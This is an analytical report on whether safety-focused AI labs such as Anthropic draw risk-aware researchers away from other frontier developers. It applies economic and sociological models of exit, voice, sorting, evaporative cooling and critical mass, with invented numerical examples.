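# Do safety-focused labs draw risk-aware researchers away from other AI developers?

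## The question and the companies it concerns

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. Some of the people who build those models think advanced AI could kill or disempower everyone, and since 2021 many of them have gathered at one lab, Anthropic. Researchers who work on AI risk disagree about whether this is good. It may have made Anthropic more careful, but it may also have made OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI less careful.

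The worry is that when a researcher concerned about AI risk joins Anthropic, another developer loses a potential objector. That developer may lose more than Anthropic gains. Anthropic already employs many people who would object to a reckless decision, so one more may change little, while at a lab with only a few, the same person might be the one who speaks up. And if a single dangerous system could harm everyone, precautions at the most careful company give little protection from a system built by the least careful one.

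People in the field have made versions of this argument for some time. In *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic*, the alignment researcher Mark Xu argued that safety researchers should want Google DeepMind to have a thriving safety department, since it has the talent and the computers to build the smartest models. Xu also argued that more safety researchers will go to Anthropic than would be best, because its stronger safety culture makes it a more pleasant place for them to work. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith called it a "real concern" that Anthropic was already taking too much of the safety community's talent, and said he was "mostly just biting the bullet" on adding to that concentration by joining the company.

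### The labs

OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Its charter commits it to building artificial general intelligence in a way that benefits all of humanity, and defines such intelligence as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI has employed many researchers on the safety of these systems since its founding, so many of the people whose job moves are now in dispute worked there early on.

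Google DeepMind is Google's AI lab and makes the Gemini models. Its founder, Demis Hassabis, has spoken in favour of international cooperation on AI, but Google makes the final decisions, so it is unclear how much his opinions count, as one reply to Xu pointed out. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, also builds AI. Elon Musk started xAI, which makes the Grok models. The rocket company SpaceX now owns xAI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*.

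Anthropic makes the Claude models. Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and five other former OpenAI employees founded it, in part because they thought OpenAI was putting too much weight on commercial products and too little on safety, Fortune reports. They left around the end of 2020 and had the company running in 2021. The Decoder, drawing on reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey, also describes a long struggle between Dario Amodei and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman over control of the language model projects, and Amodei's sense that colleagues were leaving him out of important meetings. So even Anthropic's founding is only partly an example of people leaving a lab over its attitude to risk.

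Anthropic's stated strategy is to build powerful AI carefully and succeed commercially, so that its rivals have to compete on safety. Amodei (2026) calls this a "race to the top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. If the strategy works, Anthropic improves the other labs from outside, and that benefit would have to be weighed against the loss of any risk-aware researchers it draws away from them.

Anthropic's legal form follows from the same strategy. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, describes a public benefit corporation whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. A trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects the majority of the board. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters, and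 employees get a class of stock that lets them vote on a few matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets this arrangement as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust. On that reading, Anthropic's staff have some formal influence over the company as well as informal influence.

In this report, a safety-branded lab is a frontier lab that gives safety as a main reason for its existence and recruits on that basis. Anthropic is the chief example. Anthropic still builds the technology it warns about, and it told investors that its own products could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

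### Why a lab might listen to its staff

This matters only if employees have influence. Frontier labs find it harder than companies in many other industries to ignore or replace a worker who objects, because few people can do the work. Fortune (2025) found that demand for leading researchers has far exceeded supply, and experienced researchers had reportedly received packages of up to $10 million by the spring of 2024 (Lazzaro, 2024). A researcher who leaves a lab may also join a competitor.

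Employees also know things that outsiders don't, because they work with models that the public has not seen and see which tests a company ran and which it skipped. The labs' own proposals for outside scrutiny imply that an ordinary outsider's access is not good enough. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving independent evaluators "employee-like access", and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same in a statement quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026).

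An employee can also resign publicly, which can draw attention that few petitions or policy papers get. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*.

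This leverage has limits that differ from lab to lab. Google DeepMind has held some staff to non-compete terms of six to twelve months, Fortune reported, which slows moves to rivals. OpenAI had employees sign severe non-disparagement agreements, and Anthropic once used secret ones, which Carlsmith says it has since dropped. Before joining, Carlsmith negotiated the right to publish freely on most subjects, but he still needs the company's approval to write about his own work there. Coxon left after four months, two months before any Anthropic shares would have vested, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*. Someone with four years of shares to lose would have had more financial reason to keep quiet.

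### Exit, voice and sorting

Coxon's resignation is a case of exit, which means leaving an organisation in response to a bad decision. The alternative is voice, which means staying and objecting. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what their developers intend), did this within a day. Hubinger wrote publicly that Coxon was right, estimated the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, compares the two researchers, who agreed about the danger although only Coxon left.

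The two men also had different jobs. Hubinger belongs to the safety staff, the employees whose job is to make models safe or to assess their dangers. Coxon did capabilities work on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, in which it learns from a vast body of data. Yet he was plainly a risk-aware researcher, meaning an AI researcher who thinks advanced AI could cause catastrophe and lets that belief affect where and how they work, whatever team they are on. Safety staff are a narrower group and easier to count, because their job titles identify them, but counting only them would have missed Coxon. It may also miss some of the people with the most bargaining power, because a lab can train its next model without its safety team more easily than without its pretraining team.

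Sorting is the process by which people with similar views end up at the same employer. It can happen when people apply, when companies hire and when employees leave. Coxon moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, according to The State of AI's summary of an interview with The Wall Street Journal. Anthropic also does some of the sorting when it hires. Every candidate has a culture interview, and one applicant told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the interviewer asked how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. In the investment firm SignalFire's *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate*, an Anthropic interviewee said the company is comfortable turning away even top-tier talent who do not share its mission.

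Such a filter also affects other employers, because Anthropic hires the engineers who give the hoped-for answer about safety, and able ones who shrug at the question go to work elsewhere. But the filter is imperfect, since candidates can learn what to say, and some pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching. A source told Axios that Amodei has wondered whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. Before starting at Anthropic, Carlsmith had the impression of being substantially more worried about misaligned AI than the typical employee. Fortune put the company's staff at about 2,500 by June 2026, and many of them are surely there for the pay or the interesting work. Headcount is therefore a poor measure of how many risk-aware researchers Anthropic has drawn from other employers.

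### Compared with what?

Whether the other labs have lost something depends on which alternative the present is compared with, and people who argue about Anthropic often have different alternatives in mind.

Suppose that N risk-aware researchers work at the safety-branded lab, and that a share s of them would otherwise be working at the other frontier labs. Suppose too that those labs respond by hiring r risk-aware people whom they would not otherwise have employed. The number of potential objectors the other labs have lost is then

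sN − r.

The simple version of the complaint takes s to be 1 and r to be 0, so that every recruit is a loss to a rival. With 200 researchers, half of whom would otherwise be at other labs, and 40 replacements, the loss is 60. (These numbers are made up. Nobody has measured s.)

In one comparison world, the one Xu had in mind, the same people are spread across the labs, and s is 1 by stipulation. This arrangement is attractive but demanding, since the researchers would have to accept jobs at companies they trust less, stay, and keep objecting after losing a few arguments. One person replied to Xu that Google DeepMind is too large and bureaucratic for a few more worried researchers to change it. Others saw benefits in having strong safety researchers work side by side, and spreading them out would lose those benefits.

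In another possible world, the same people work outside the labs, in nonprofits, universities or government. Xu thought the choice between a frontier lab and an outside body mattered more than the choice between Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Paul Christiano, for example, left OpenAI for a nonprofit and then joined the US government's AI Safety Institute. A contributor to *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, an online debate about safety work at the labs, went further, arguing that talented idealists should stay away and leave the labs to less talented and "sketchy-looking" recruits. Compared with this world, Anthropic has taken no one from OpenAI or Meta, because s is 0. It has taken people from the bodies that might regulate or criticise all of the labs, which could be worse but is a separate complaint.

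In the remaining scenario, there is no safety-branded lab, and fewer people worried about AI risk enter the field at all. Some of Anthropic's staff would have gone to OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Others would have found AI work too dangerous or distasteful, and would be teaching philosophy or writing trading software. Here s lies somewhere between 0 and 1, because other labs lose nothing when a safety-focused lab hires someone who would never have joined them. Carlsmith feels worse about the AI landscape when he imagines it without Anthropic. But he adds that the exercise requires trying to picture what all of the company's current staff would be doing instead, and that its pull on talent is one reason the exercise might mislead.

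The first two hypothetical worlds are proposals about where people ought to work, so they are more useful to a researcher choosing between two job offers. Only the last is an attempt to describe what would have happened without Anthropic, so it is the one to use in deciding whether the company caused a loss.

In 2024, the safety researcher Jan Leike and the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman both went from OpenAI to Anthropic. Their moves are some evidence that Anthropic draws researchers away from other developers, since both men already worked at a frontier lab and Leike's new job was nearly identical to his old one. But Leike had resigned before announcing the new post, complaining that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". If Anthropic had not existed, he might have stayed and fought, or might have gone to a university. Schulman soon left Anthropic as well, for the start-up Thinking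 Machines, according to the forum thread *John Schulman leaves OpenAI for Anthropic*. These moves do not show how many people would have stayed at OpenAI without Anthropic to hire them.

### Objectors, objections and decisions

Even if the other labs have fewer risk-aware researchers than they would have had, the claim that they now make worse decisions would need separate evidence that the absence of these researchers changed the labs' decisions and that the changes were for the worse.

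The number of objectors and the strength of their objections can move in opposite directions. Strength here means how often people object, how openly, and how much it hurts a company to ignore them. Coxon was one person, but drew 28 times as many views as Leike's resignation from OpenAI, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). One worry Carlsmith lists about concentration is that it could make people less willing to speak out against Anthropic in particular. A lab could then have more potential objectors than any of its rivals but hear fairly mild objections from them.

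Whether decisions get worse is a separate question, because management can hear a strong objection, agree with it and carry on. Amodei responded to Coxon's resignation by saying "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". In paddo's view, the plan Amodei then published was a plan to keep building. That is a little harsh, since Amodei argued in his essay of the same month that the industry must improve its models more slowly. But he attributed this change of mind to developments over the preceding months, so it would be rash to credit Coxon with it.

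Pressure from rivals can also lead a lab's managers to make worse decisions, even if none of their worried staff leave. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, but that he feared what would come later: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

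## Theory: how departures change the workforce left behind

The terms exit and voice come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book about what customers and members do when a firm, a school or a political party gets worse. Economists of the time mostly studied exit, such as switching to a competitor, while political scientists mostly studied voice, such as campaigning and protest. Hirschman asked how the availability of one affects the use of the other. Much of the worry about Anthropic comes from applying his answer to AI labs.

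One of Hirschman's examples was the Nigerian railway, whose service stayed poor even though trucks competed with it for freight. The customers who cared most about good service, and who would otherwise have complained the most, had moved to trucks. The lost income did not force the railway to improve either, because it could rely on public money. Hirschman thought public schools could decline in the same way if the parents most concerned about education moved their children to private schools.

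On this account, easy exit removes the members most likely to use voice. The argument assumes that the people quickest to leave over a decline are also the most willing to complain about it, which seems true of many risk-aware researchers. Unlike the railway, a frontier lab suffers when skilled people leave, but its managers may still draw the wrong lesson. A manager who loses a researcher to Anthropic may offer the next one more money rather than run more safety tests.

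### The threat to leave

Hirschman also thought that exit could help voice, because managers listen more carefully to someone who can credibly threaten to leave. Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* restates this relationship as a game. Members give something up if they leave, and leaders can keep them by choosing a different policy. Members also give something up to gain voice, meaning a say in setting that policy, but it wins them a share of what both sides gain when nobody leaves.

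Suppose that losing a research team would cost a lab $50 million, and that the safety tests the team wants would cost $20 million (both figures are invented). The lab is $30 million better off running the tests than losing the team, so a team that can credibly threaten to leave has a good chance of getting the tests. If the team has nowhere else to go, the lab can refuse the tests and keep the team anyway.

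A safety-branded lab can therefore strengthen voice at its rivals. A Google DeepMind researcher with an open offer from Anthropic can press harder for change than one without an offer. But the threat of leaving works only on managers who want to keep that researcher, and only until the researcher leaves. A researcher who accepts the offer without first asking for anything has not used voice.

Theory does not settle which effect is larger. In *Market Structure, Quality and Consumer Behavior*, Beard, Macher and Mayo modelled dissatisfied customers who could complain, switch or stay loyal, and found that competition could either increase or reduce complaints. Their data on complaints about local telephone service gave considerable support to Hirschman's conjecture. This is mildly encouraging for his theory, but telephone customers do not risk a promotion by complaining, as employees might.

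Hirschman also argued that people cannot fully escape an organisation whose output affects everyone by leaving it. A parent who moves a child to a private school still lives among people educated in the public schools. Similarly, a researcher who leaves OpenAI is still exposed to whatever OpenAI builds. Members of such an organisation therefore have a reason to stay if it would get worse without them. Hirschman noticed that this reasoning can also keep people in their jobs too long, and he had in mind the American officials who disagreed with the Vietnam War but did not resign.

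### Evaporative cooling

One departure can cause another through a process called evaporative cooling. When the most worried employees leave a lab, the remaining group is less worried overall. The next most worried employees then have fewer colleagues who agree with them, and some of them may leave too.

*Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2007) takes its name from a technique physicists use to chill a gas. They hold the atoms in a trap that only unusually fast ones can escape. Each atom that escapes carries away more than the average energy, so the remaining gas is colder.

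Yudkowsky's essay was about cults that seem to become more fanatical after a prophecy fails. The usual explanation is that members who have given away their property cannot bear to admit a mistake, so they believe more strongly. Yudkowsky suggested that the membership also changes, because the relatively sceptical members, who had been restraining the others, leave first. The group's average belief then becomes more extreme even if no individual has changed their mind. Undecided members may also shift later, because they now hear arguments from only one side.

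The evidence in Yudkowsky's essay is anecdotal. One anecdote is from *When Prophecy Fails*, a classic study of a flying-saucer cult, in which a member walked out as soon as the saucer failed to land. A reader replied with a 2011 article by Vaughan Bell, who reported that in later studies of failed prophecies, believers mostly made minor adjustments to their beliefs and did not zealously recruit new members. Those studies weaken the claim that cults come back stronger, but they provide less evidence about who leaves first, which is the part that matters for AI labs.

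In a hypothetical company, ten employees have levels of concern about AI from 0 to 9, with one person at each level. Each employee leaves if their level exceeds the group's average by more than 2.5.

- The average is 4.5, so anyone above 7 leaves. The employees at levels 8 and 9 go.
- The average of the remaining eight is 3.5, so anyone above 6 leaves. The employee at level 7 goes.
- The average is now 3, so anyone above 5.5 leaves. The employee at level 6 goes.
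- The average is now 2.5, so anyone above 5 would leave. Nobody is above 5, and the process stops.

Only two people wanted to leave at first, but four have gone, and the average has fallen from 4.5 to 2.5. The employees at levels 6 and 7 left because their colleagues had changed, not because they had become more worried or the company had become more reckless. *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* advises tolerating dissenters for longer than seems justified, because once a group has expelled its outliers, "someone else will become the oddball".

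The figure of 2.5 is how much disagreement people will tolerate before they leave, which depends partly on where else they can work. Suppose the same ten people would tolerate a gap of 4 if there were no safety-branded lab to join. Then only the employee at level 9 would leave, and the average would settle at 4. The option of joining such a lab would therefore have raised the number of departures from one to four, but it would account for only three of the four, because the employee at level 9 would have left anyway.

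The result also depends on having people at every level. A second company might have eight employees at level 2, one at level 8 and one at level 9. The average is 3.3, so the two worried employees leave, and the average falls to 2. Nobody follows them, because nobody else was close to leaving. A lab with a small, very worried minority among largely unconcerned engineers would be more like this second company. It would lose its objectors all at once rather than through a chain of departures.

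Other people would have more reason to stay as colleagues leave. If a researcher stays at a lab because few colleagues share their concern, each departure from that group strengthens their reason to stay. Hirschman's point about organisations whose output affects everyone suggests that this is sensible for someone who thinks they can influence decisions.

### Workers who share their employer's mission

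Evaporative cooling explains why people might leave a lab where few colleagues agree with them. A labour economics model in Besley and Ghatak's *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* explains why another employer would want to hire them, and what both sides would gain. The paper studies organisations such as schools, hospitals and charities, whose staff often care about the work itself as well as the pay.

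In the model, one employer hires one worker for a project that can succeed or fail. The worker chooses an amount of effort, e, which is also the probability of success, and effort costs the worker e²/2. The employer cannot observe effort, so it offers a bonus, b, for success. The worker also gets a personal benefit, θ, from a success, and θ is larger when the worker and employer have the same mission. The worker's best choice is

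e = b + θ.

Personal motivation therefore works like a bonus that the employer does not have to pay. If success is worth π to the employer, π is larger than θ, and the worker has poor alternatives, the employer's best bonus is (π − θ)/2. For example, if π is 0.5, a worker who shares the mission, with θ at 0.3, gets a bonus of 0.1 and succeeds 40% of the time. A worker with a different mission, with θ at 0.1, gets a larger bonus of 0.2 but succeeds only 30% of the time.

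AI researchers usually have excellent alternatives, which changes how an employer benefits from hiring people who share its mission. In the model, when a worker's other options are good enough, the employer has to match them, and those options alone determine effort. A worker who shares the mission then works no harder than one who doesn't, but accepts a smaller bonus. So the model gives a safety-branded lab some advantage in hiring risk-aware researchers, though this may reduce its wage bill more than it improves its research.

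Besley and Ghatak also proved that any stable arrangement pairs workers with employers of the same type. Otherwise, some worker and employer could both gain by leaving their current partners and contracting with each other. This makes it hard to keep risk-aware researchers spread across the labs, because they and a safety-branded lab would have a standing reason to contract with each other.

The efficiency gain is not necessarily a gain for safety. The model assumes that mission-driven organisations produce things that benefit people, such as education or medical care. It also predicts that sorting makes both sides of the market more productive. If risk-aware researchers go to Anthropic and other labs replace them with people who mainly want to build powerful models quickly, those labs will also have better-matched workers, and may build dangerous systems sooner or for less money.

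Sorting could also change what those labs try to do. In one version of the model, the employer can commit to a mission on a scale from 0 to 1, and both employer and worker care which point it chooses. If the employer prefers 0.2 and the worker prefers 0.8, the employer's best choice can be a compromise at 0.5, because the worker's extra motivation makes up for the employer's disappointment. If that worker leaves and someone who also prefers 0.2 takes the job, the employer no longer has a reason to compromise. The example exaggerates one employee's influence, since a real lab has thousands, but it shows how a departure could change a lab's policy even if the person who left had never openly objected to anything.

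Good matching between staff and mission makes an organisation harder to change, because staff who joined for one mission lose motivation when a new leader or an outside donor imposes another. This resistance may be an advantage for a safety-branded lab, since managers who abandoned its safety commitments would demoralise the people they rely on. At a lab whose staff joined to build things fast, the same resistance would hinder a leader who wanted to slow down.

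### Staff do not get a vote

A well-known result in economics favours voice over exit. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) models investors and consumers who dislike pollution. Each person gives some weight, λ, to the welfare of others, from 0 for pure selfishness to 1 if others count as much as oneself. In one of the paper's examples, an early COVID-19 vaccine would cost a doctor 30, bring the doctor a benefit of 20 and bring other people a benefit of 100. The doctor will get it only if λ is above 0.1.

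A polluting firm in the model does damage h, which it can avoid by paying a cost d. Cleaning up is worthwhile for society when h is greater than d. If shareholders vote on whether a firm should clean up, someone with small holdings in many firms loses almost nothing when one of them does, so even a tiny concern for others is enough to decide their vote. If most shareholders have some such concern (a λ above 0), voting therefore produces the best outcome for society.

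Exit does worse under those conditions. When concerned investors sell their shares, the price falls and selfish investors buy some of them, which partly undoes the effect. Only investors whose concern for others (λ) is above some cutoff take part. Unless the most concerned will bear most of the cleanup cost themselves, nobody exits and no firm changes. Exit can also push firms into cleanups that cost more than the damage they prevent. It is more effective than voting only when the majority is purely selfish, because a vote then achieves nothing.

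The argument about exit applies fairly well to AI labs. Broccardo and colleagues concentrate on consumer boycotts but call worker boycotts "conceptually similar". When risk-aware researchers refuse to work at a lab, less concerned people can take the jobs, much as selfish investors buy the cheap shares. How much this offsets the refusal depends on how easily the lab can find equally good people. Leading researchers are scarce, so the offset is probably incomplete.

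The part about voice does not apply to employees, because it depends on a binding vote, and employees have no vote on most company policy, even at Anthropic, where they have a special class of stock. Management can refuse what an objecting employee asks for. The employee may also lose a promotion, or their job and any unvested shares, for asking.

This difference makes losing the most worried people more serious. In a secret ballot, an engineer only slightly concerned about safety would vote for a sensible precaution, since voting does the engineer no harm. If a lab of 1,000 lost its 50 most worried employees, it would lose 50 votes, and most results would stay the same. But where people suffer for objecting, the slightly concerned engineer keeps quiet, and those 50 people may have been making nearly all the objections.

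The model also assumes that everyone knows how much damage the pollution does, but people at frontier labs disagree about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. An engineer who cares a great deal about other people but thinks the danger is imaginary would vote against an expensive precaution, so even a staff ballot might not protect anyone.

### One objector in each team

If objections come from a small number of people, it matters how many groups inside the labs have at least one of them. Suppose there are three labs with 1,000 employees each, working in teams of ten, so that there are 300 teams in total. Of the 3,000 employees, 300 are risk-aware, and each lab assigns people to teams at random. If a share p of a lab's employees are risk-aware, the chance that a team has at least one risk-aware member is approximately

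1 − (1 − p)¹⁰.

With 100 risk-aware people at each of the three labs, p is 0.1 and each team has a 65% chance of including a potential objector, so about 195 teams have one. Suppose sorting puts 240 of the 300 at a safety-branded lab and leaves 30 at each of the others, which fill their vacant posts with unconcerned people. The chance rises to 94% at the safety-branded lab and falls to 26% at the other two. The total drops to about 146 teams, although the number of risk-aware people has not changed.

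The loss occurs because many risk-aware researchers at the safety-branded lab now duplicate each other. Its average team has 2.4 of them, and any beyond the first add nothing to this count. If one more risk-aware researcher moves there from one of the other labs and swaps places with someone unconcerned, there is a 76% chance that the researcher was the only risk-aware member of their old team, but only an 8% chance that their new team had none. This difference underlies the complaint that Anthropic gains less from a recruit than another lab loses.

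This result depends heavily on random assignment, though. If every lab instead put all its risk-aware people in teams of their own, the 300 people would fill 30 teams whether or not they were spread across three labs, so sorting would not change the total. Real labs are somewhere in between. Safety staff often work together, while risk-aware people who work on capabilities, as Coxon did, are more scattered. On this measure, a lab may lose more when a worried engineer leaves a pretraining team than when a member of a large safety team does.

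The calculation also assumes that one risk-aware person can make a difference to a team. If it takes three or four objectors to change a decision, gathering risk-aware people together can look much better. A potential objector may also stay silent.

### Replacement

The sorted example did not include replacement, the hiring of new risk-aware people into vacated posts. In that example, the two other labs each lost 70 risk-aware people, or 140 in total. The table shows roughly how many teams have at least one risk-aware member without replacement and with two levels of replacement.

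| Risk-aware people at each lab | Teams at the safety-branded lab | Teams at each other lab | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 100 / 100 (evenly spread) | 65 | 65 | 195 |
| 240 / 30 / 30 (sorted, no replacement) | 94 | 26 | 146 |
| 240 / 69 / 69 (39 replacements at each other lab) | 94 | 51 | 196 |
| 240 / 100 / 100 (70 replacements at each other lab) | 94 | 65 | 224 |

The total recovers when each of the other labs hires 39 new risk-aware people, so 78 replacements make up for 140 departures. But the other labs still have 14 fewer such teams each than they started with, and the total has recovered only because the safety-branded lab has 29 more. If the main danger comes from the least careful lab, extra teams at the most careful one do little to make up for this loss. The other labs return to their starting level only when they replace all 140 people. If only half of those 140 would otherwise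 have worked at the other labs, 70 replacements would be enough to bring the earlier formula, sN − r, to zero.

Replacements also have to add to the total number of worried researchers at the other developers. If Meta hires one from Google DeepMind, the shortage shrinks at Meta and grows at Google DeepMind. Someone hired from a university or a nonprofit does count as a replacement, although their old employer loses them. Newcomers may also have less influence at first than the people they replace, who knew the managers and had worked on earlier models, and a head count would miss that difference.

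Evaporative cooling makes replacement even harder. In the ten-employee example, suppose the company starts hiring as soon as the employees at levels 8 and 9 have left. To keep the employee at level 7, it would need to hire four people at level 7 at the same time, twice as many as it lost. If it waits until the employees at levels 7 and 6 have also left, it would need to hire five. A single recruit at level 7 would then leave because the average would be only about 3.1.

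## Theory: the case for gathering safety researchers in one lab

In the count above, teams received full credit for a single objector. This is generous, because colleagues can dismiss one worried engineer as an eccentric, and a manager can thank that engineer without changing anything. One defence of gathering risk-aware researchers at Anthropic is that objectors need a critical mass, meaning the minimum number or share of like-minded people needed to change an organisation's decisions.

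### If a team needs three voices

Take the same three labs, with 1,000 employees each in teams of ten, and the same 300 risk-aware people. Suppose now that a team changes its plans only if at least three of its members are risk-aware. If a share p of a lab's employees are risk-aware and the lab assigns people at random, the chance that a team has at least three is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ − 10p(1 − p)⁹ − 45p²(1 − p)⁸.

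The subtracted terms are the chances that a team has no risk-aware members, exactly one or exactly two. With 100 risk-aware people at each lab, a team has a 7% chance of having at least three, so about 21 of the 300 teams qualify. With 240 at the safety-branded lab and 30 at each of the others, the chance is 44% at the first lab and 0.3% at the other two, so about 45 teams qualify. Sorting therefore more than doubles the number of useful teams when a team needs three risk-aware members, whereas it reduced the number by a quarter when one was enough.

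| Risk-aware members a team needs | Teams that qualify, evenly spread (100 / 100 / 100) | Teams that qualify, sorted (240 / 30 / 30) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 195 | 146 |
| 2 | 79 | 80 |
| 3 | 21 | 45 |
| 4 | 4 | 20 |

If it takes two risk-aware researchers to influence a lab, gathering them in one lab works about equally well as spreading them across several. Whether gathering them is better therefore depends on whether influence takes one researcher or several. Tipping points have been measured in other settings, but nobody has measured one at a frontier lab.

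Sorting raises the total number of teams with three risk-aware members, but puts nearly all of them in one lab. When the researchers are spread out, each of the three labs has about seven such teams. After sorting, the safety-branded lab has about 44, and the other two probably have none.

Managers could also form such groups without moving people between companies, by deliberately placing risk-aware people in threes. With 300 risk-aware people, they could form groups in about 100 teams, whether those people worked at one lab or three. That is more than double the number that sorting achieves with random assignment. But this requires managers who want effective objectors in their teams, and a lab with such managers probably needs objectors less.

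The same reasoning applies to a company as a whole. Suppose a lab changes its policy once risk-aware people reach some share of its workforce. If that share is 20%, gathering them in one lab changes policy there, while spreading them evenly changes policy nowhere. If it is 5%, spreading them changes policy at three labs, while gathering them changes it at only one. So the critical-mass argument works only if the threshold is too high for an evenly spread minority to reach but low enough for a concentrated one.

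### When people need different amounts of company

These calculations assume that risk-aware people always speak and that only the listeners have a threshold. The sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) gives a more general model, in which each person chooses between two actions, such as objecting or keeping quiet. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must object before that person will, because at that point the benefits of objecting begin to outweigh the drawbacks. The model uses the distribution of thresholds to calculate how many people end up objecting.

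Granovetter's best-known example has 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 acts alone, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to act. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have acted. If a second person with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, only the person with threshold 0 acts.

If the two groups were staff deciding whether to object to a product launch, 100 people in the first group would object and only one in the second would. An outsider would probably conclude that the first group was alarmed and the second was content, even though their attitudes are nearly identical.

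A single departure can therefore reduce the number of objectors at a lab by almost any amount. If the person with threshold 99 leaves the first group for Anthropic, the other 99 still object. If the person with threshold 1 leaves, only one person still objects, and if the person with threshold 0 leaves, nobody does. Evaporative cooling makes this worse if the most worried people, who leave first, would also have objected first. But a recruit can also increase the number of objectors. If the second group hires someone with threshold 1, everybody in it objects.

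There can also be more than one stable outcome. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* credits this finding to Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on such models at about the same time as Granovetter. Suppose three engineers would each object if the other two did. They may all stay silent, but if all three objected, none would want to take it back. To reach that second outcome, they need to learn what the others think as well as work in the same building. A company that asks every candidate about safety makes this easier, since its employees can guess that many of their colleagues are worried too.

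### Better research in one place

Safety researchers may do more or better research when they work alongside other strong researchers. This was one of the main counterpoints to Mark Xu's 2024 post, *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic*.

Xu had other arguments for Google DeepMind besides its talent and computers. Anthropic rented its computers, and Xu thought it might be in trouble if a supplier such as Amazon started a competing lab and stopped renting out most of its computers. Google DeepMind had recently opened a safety team in the San Francisco Bay Area, so people who had chosen Anthropic for its location now had an alternative. Xu had also heard, second hand, that many safety researchers joined Anthropic without considering Google DeepMind at all. If that is true, some of the concentration is a mistake, and it might shrink if more researchers also interviewed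 at Google DeepMind.

Xu accepted that safety work at Google DeepMind involved more politics and bureaucracy, and so might be less productive. But lower productivity would matter most if a researcher's impact came mainly from the research itself, which Xu thought possible but not very plausible.

One commenter replying to Xu took the opposite view, that research productivity probably matters more than influence. The commenter suggested that gathering strong safety researchers in one place might bring compounding returns, because they learn from each other and give each other good feedback. The commenter also guessed that Anthropic gives its safety teams substantially more computing power per researcher. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, which compares the labs' published research, adds that safety researchers at Google DeepMind seem to report more difficulty getting resources. This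 is consistent with the commenter's guess, but it is weak evidence because it comes from the writer's acquaintances.

The gains from gathering researchers in one lab can't compound forever. A group of 300 people contains about 45,000 possible pairs of collaborators, compared with about 15,000 in three groups of 100, but nobody works closely with 299 colleagues. A researcher with 20 excellent colleagues may gain little from the next 100. Senior researchers can also supervise only a few junior ones each, so a lab that hires most of the senior people leaves beginners elsewhere with few people to learn from. Researchers at other labs can read whatever Anthropic publishes, which spreads some of the benefit of concentration but also makes working in the same office less important.

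Xu's worry about computing power has held up less well. *Hot take*, a harsher essay from the same year, argued that safety-minded people who broke away from large labs were giving up the money, computing power and standing they needed, and predicted that Anthropic would lose relevance. Anthropic has instead become a leading frontier lab, so researchers no longer have to choose between safety-minded colleagues and access to the most capable models.

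### O-rings and Swiss cheese

Another commenter told Xu that the best allocation depends on whether a lab's safety work resembles an O-ring or Swiss cheese. In O-ring work, one weak part ruins the whole, as when the failure of a rubber seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In Swiss cheese work, each layer covers for the faults of the others, like stacked slices with holes in different places, and an accident happens only if the holes line up.

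Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, modelled work in which a mistake in any of several tasks can spoil the product. In a simple version with two tasks, the chance of success is the product of the two workers' chances of doing their tasks correctly. Suppose that two workers have a chance a and two others have a lower chance b. Two firms that each employ a matched pair have a² + b² expected successes between them, while two firms with mixed pairs have 2ab. The difference is

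a² + b² − 2ab = (a − b)²,

which is always positive when a and b differ. Kremer showed that the most skilled workers therefore end up together, as motivated workers and employers with the same mission did in Besley and Ghatak's model.

For an AI example, suppose that each of two labs has two safety jobs to fill. Two careful researchers do their jobs correctly 90% of the time, and two less careful ones do so 50% of the time. The careful pair can work together, or each lab can have one of them. In the O-ring case a lab stays safe only if both jobs go right, and in the Swiss-cheese case it stays safe unless both go wrong. (The figures are invented, and mistakes are independent of each other.)

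| | Careful pair at one lab | One careful researcher at each lab |
|---|---|---|
| O-ring: chance that each lab is safe | 81% and 25% | 45% and 45% |
| O-ring: at least one lab is safe | 86% | 70% |
| O-ring: both labs are safe | 20% | 20% |
| Swiss cheese: chance that each lab is safe | 99% and 75% | 95% and 95% |
| Swiss cheese: at least one lab is safe | over 99% | over 99% |
| Swiss cheese: both labs are safe | 74% | 90% |

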